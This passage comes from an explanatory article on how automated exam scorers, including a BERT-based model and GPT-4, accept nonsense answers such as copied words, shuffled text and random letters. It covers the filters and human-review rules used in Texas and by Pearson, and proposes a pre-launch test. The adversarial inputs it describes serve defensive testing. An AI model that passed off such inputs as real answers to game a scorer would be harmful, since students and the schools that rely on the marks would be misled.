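When training included the trick used in the test, ACTA accepted it far less often and remained about as accurate on real answers. Protection against tricks left out of training varied. Training on copied words and summaries cut the acceptance of lists from 43.5% to 6.7%, but training on summaries and lists did not reduce the acceptance of copied words.

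Yarmohammadtoosky and colleagues conclude that tricks that fool the grader more often make better training material, but their figures don't fit that conclusion well. Lists fooled ACTA most often, yet after training that included them, ACTA accepted copied words slightly more often than before. The amount of training material may matter more. The researchers had 14,657 answers made of copied words but only 573 summaries and 584 lists, so leaving out copied words removed more than nine tenths of the nonsense from the training material.

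Combining ACTA with four medical versions of BERT somewhat reduced the acceptance of unfamiliar copied words, to 4.0%, but it requires running five models instead of one.

The researchers tested GPT-4 with three prompts. The first gave the question and the student's answer, the second added examples of correct answers, and the third kept the examples but left out the question. The first did best overall, and the table shows its results. GPT-4 accepted fewer of the lists than ACTA did after training, but more of the copied words. The comparison is rough because GPT-4 marked only 100 answers of each kind.

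GPT-4's explanations suggest why it accepted some copied words. In some cases it apparently worked out the diagnosis from the question and then credited the student with it, although the answer contained no relevant information. In the same exam, it also rejected some correct answers over minor misspellings. This was an old version of GPT-4, so newer versions may not make the same errors.

### Filters that count unknown words

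A filter flags suspicious answers before marking begins, without changing the scorer. Ding and colleagues assumed that cheating is rare, so a teacher could check the flagged answers by hand if the filter didn't raise too many false alarms.

Their better filter used a spelling checker with a dictionary extended to include the corrected vocabulary of student answers. It flagged an answer if more than 86% of its words were non-words, the threshold that gave the best average of nonsense caught and real answers kept. The filter caught much of the character-level nonsense but also flagged 3.6% of real answers.

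These numbers are puzzling. Students misspell about 3% of words, so hardly any real answer should consist of 86% non-words, except perhaps in question 10, where stray spaces split words. The threshold would also miss some of the nonsense it was meant to catch, such as the researchers' example made of five-character pieces from student answers, in which at most three quarters of the "words" are non-words. Both results would make more sense if the filter required 86% of the words to be real, and so flagged any answer with more than 14% non-words.

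A spelling filter can't stop nonsense made of real words, however the filter works. Of the 25 kinds of adversarial answer, 14 consist of real words, including the shuffled answers that the n-gram scorer accepted most often.

The false alarm rate is also a bigger problem if cheating is rare, because most flagged answers would then be honest. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is nonsense and the filter catches every such answer. Among 100,000 answers, it would flag 100 nonsense answers and about 3,600 honest ones. Giving all of them a zero would be indefensible, but having a teacher read about 3,700 answers might be acceptable.

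The other filter used perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text is to a language model. For a text of $N$ words, it is:

$$PP = \Bigl(\prod_{i=1}^{N} p(w_i)\Bigr)^{-1/N}$$

Here $p(w_i)$ is the model's probability for word $i$. Ding and colleagues used a unigram model, which ignores word order and sets each word's probability to its share of all the words in the training answers. A word that never occurs in those answers has a probability of zero. One such word makes the whole product zero and the perplexity infinite, however ordinary the rest of the answer is. The filter rejected every answer with infinite perplexity, so it rejected any answer that contained a new word.

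If one word in 50 is new, about 55% of 40-word answers contain at least one new word, and the filter did reject more than half of the real answers. But an answer from the training data would still pass if its words were scrambled, because every word appears in that data and the model doesn't use word order.

Most language models avoid infinite perplexity by reserving a little probability for unseen words, a technique called smoothing. Suppose the familiar words in a 40-word answer give a perplexity of 200, and the model assigns a new word a probability of 1 in 100,000. Replacing one familiar word with a new one raises the perplexity only to about 234. A text made entirely of new words would have a perplexity of 100,000. A threshold between the two would separate random letters from most honest answers, but it would still accept shuffled answers.

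### How testing programmes handle gibberish

Large testing programmes don't leave these answers to the scorer alone. In Texas, for example, software marks most of the written answers in the state's school tests, known as STAAR. According to the Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* (2024), the software marked all 9.7 million written answers from that spring's reading and writing tests, and people marked 28.2% of them again. When a person marked an answer, their mark was final.

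The software can label an answer with a condition code if the text doesn't meet the minimum requirements or needs a closer look.

| What the software detects | What happens |
|---|---|
| Nothing written | Zero |
| A refusal such as "I don't know", or only symbols | Zero |
| More than 30 characters, mainly in Spanish | Zero |
| Too few words (fewer than nine for an essay) | Zero |
| Mostly the same text over and over | Zero |
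| An essay mostly copied from the passage or the question | Zero |
| Too few recognised words | An expert marks it |
| An essay with an unusual pattern of marks | An expert marks it |
| Text that a separate model classes as unscorable | An expert marks it |

An earlier description, the Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023), said that answers with condition codes went to human scorers. By spring 2024, only three of the nine codes led to human scoring.

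The rule on recognised words is the one most relevant to random letters. It compares two counts of letters:

$$r = \frac{\text{letters in recognised words}}{\text{letters in all words}}$$

A word counts as recognised if it occurs in the scorer's training answers. The title string "nswvtnvakgxpm" would have an $r$ of zero, regardless of its bigrams' weights or the default mark. The examples below assume a large set of training answers about pandas.

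| Answer | Share of dictionary words | $r$ |
|---|---|---|
| Pandas eat bamboo | 100% | 100% |
| Pendas are eating bambboo | 50% | 41% |
| The same, if "bambboo" occurs in the training answers | 50% | 73% |
| bamboo Pandas eat like to | 100% | 100% |
| nswvtnvakgxpm | 0% | 0% |

The Texas rule accepts common misspellings that a dictionary would reject, because it recognises mistakes that other students have made. It is no better than a dictionary at catching shuffled answers.

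In spring 2024, the final version of the software flagged about 65,000 answers under this rule, or roughly one in 150. Experts gave a score of zero to 97–100% of them, depending on the question. Ding and colleagues had doubted that students would type random characters. The Texas report doesn't describe what the flagged answers contained, but text that a scorer can't recognise is evidently common in a test of this size.

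The rule on unusual marks produced very different results. For example, it flags essays when the marks from the scorer's two models differ by more than a point. Experts gave a zero for ideas to only 8% of the flagged essays in grade 3 and 48% in grade 6. An automatic zero would have been wrong for many of these students, so human review was worth its cost here.

The separate model for unscorable text was rarely used. The developers wanted to train it on answers that people had labelled as unscorable, but most questions had too few of these. They could add made-up nonsense, but the model might then recognise only the kinds they had thought of. The detector that Cahill and colleagues built for BABEL essays, which ETS patented in 2023, has the same limitation.

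### Confidence is a different check

Texas also uses a regression to estimate how likely each of the software's marks is to match a human one, and sends the tenth of answers with the lowest confidence to human scorers. On short answers, the software's marks exactly matched human marks 87% of the time in a random sample but only 73% of the time in the low-confidence group. Human scorers also agreed with each other less often in that group, 79% of the time compared with 85%. The check evidently finds answers that are hard to mark, and the Texas Education Agency says these often lie on the border between two marks.

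Gibberish may not be in that group. The developers removed answers that people had labelled as unscorable before training the scorer and the confidence model, so nothing in the training data would lead the confidence model to assign low confidence to a high mark for random letters. A low-confidence rule is therefore a poor substitute for requiring a minimum share of recognised words.

The published agreement figures leave out the same answers, so they don't measure rejection either. The report's table of expert marks for flagged answers helps, but it omits gibberish that no rule flagged. Texas could estimate how much of this there is from the random tenth of answers that people mark anyway. Human scorers can label an answer "indecipherable", and the agency could count how often they did so when the software had given the answer points.

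### What "cannot be scored" means elsewhere

Pearson combines similar checks in its English test, PTE Academic. Hughes and Clesham describe a set of rules called the content gatekeeper, which gives zero to answers that are unintelligible, completely off-topic, of unsuitable length or not in English. From 2022, the software also gave zero to any answer whose score for memorized templates exceeded a threshold. The company chose thresholds that would produce few false alarms but let some offending answers through, and in 2024 it announced that people would also review flagged answers.

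In California, human scorers use condition codes for answers that they can't score. Under ETS's *Hand Scoring Condition Codes*, each code counts as a zero, and on the state's interim tests the code doesn't appear in the student's results. A teacher then can't tell a student who misunderstood the question from one who typed nonsense or wrote in another language. Texas Education Agency (2024) announced that it would start including the codes for essays, with a glossary, in the data it sends to school districts.

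When the scorer doesn't recognise an input, returning no mark and letting a person decide would be more useful than returning a zero with a label. It would also remove the harm that a passing default mark can do.

### Who loses points?

Character n-grams were supposed to help students who know the answer but can't spell it. Removing the fragments, counting non-words and requiring recognised words all put these students at a disadvantage again. An average over all students can hide this. If 5% of students spell so badly that their QWK drops by a third, the overall QWK may barely change.

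In Texas, experts gave points to roughly 400 of the 65,000 answers flagged for having too few recognised words, an estimate based on rounded percentages. About a third of the flagged answers came from grade 3, the youngest of the eight groups tested, where children are still learning to spell and some may be new to English. The Texas Education Agency suggests that it might stop sending such answers to people because nearly all of them get a zero. That would reduce human marking by about 2%, but several hundred students, many of them eight or nine years old, would lose points on answers that a person could understand.

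Automatic zeros are a further risk for students still learning English, whom Texas calls emergent bilingual. The Texas Tribune (2024) reported that answers with a lot of slang or words from another language would go to a human, but answers written mainly in Spanish got an automatic zero on the English tests in spring 2024. (People mark all answers to the Spanish version.) The software agreed with human scorers about as well for emergent bilingual students as for others. But the agency calculated this after removing answers with condition codes, so the comparison doesn't show whether these students receive more automatic zeros.

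Yarmohammadtoosky and colleagues likewise warn that defences against gaming could penalize non-native speakers for ordinary variation in language. They didn't measure whether theirs do.

An appeal can correct some mistakes. In Texas, a school district can pay to have a person mark an answer again and gets the fee back if the mark changes. Longview News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* reports that one Dallas high school submitted 59 tests and 22 received higher scores, which moved seven students from failing their English exam to passing it. The school presumably chose tests that it thought deserved more, so the rate is a poor guide to the average test, and the report doesn't link the changes to filters. Appeals also depend on somebody noticing the mistake, and a student who is used to low marks may not question another zero.

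### A minimal test before a scorer goes live

A developer can check for most of these problems in an afternoon, because software can generate and mark the nonsense answers. Each question has to be tested separately, because the default mark and the weights differ between questions.

| Input | What the result reveals |
|---|---|
| A blank answer and strings of symbols the scorer has never seen | The default mark |
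| Random letters, at 10, 50 and 250 characters | Credit for short fragments or for length |
| Random English words | Credit for length and common words |
| Nouns and phrases copied from the question | Credit for topic vocabulary |
| Correct answers with the words shuffled | Credit for words regardless of what they say |
| Real answers that people marked zero | Whether the scorer can recognise an ordinary wrong answer |
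| Correct answers with realistic misspellings added | The cost to weak spellers |

For the first five rows, the developer should report the ARR for each kind of nonsense and each question, alongside the QWK on real answers. QWK alone may not reveal that a scorer never gives a zero. A separate column should show the share of nonsense answers that get full marks, because giving nonsense three points out of three is a worse error than giving it one.

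With 1,000 strings of each kind, the results are precise enough for most purposes. If a scorer accepts none of one kind, its true acceptance rate for that kind is very probably below 0.3%. With 100 strings, the same result would only show that the rate is very probably below about 3%.

A scoring system with filters can give an answer a mark, give it an automatic zero or refer it to a person. The developer should count each outcome separately for nonsense and for real answers, and again for the weakest spellers and for language learners. Otherwise a filter that refers one in three language learners to a person could look like a perfect defence against nonsense.

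The test also has to be repeated after every retraining, because new training answers change the weights and intercepts. In Texas, the developers retrain the scorer for each question on answers from the current test a few days after testing ends, and this second version gives the final marks. A scorer that rejected all nonsense in the spring trial could have a passing default mark after retraining.
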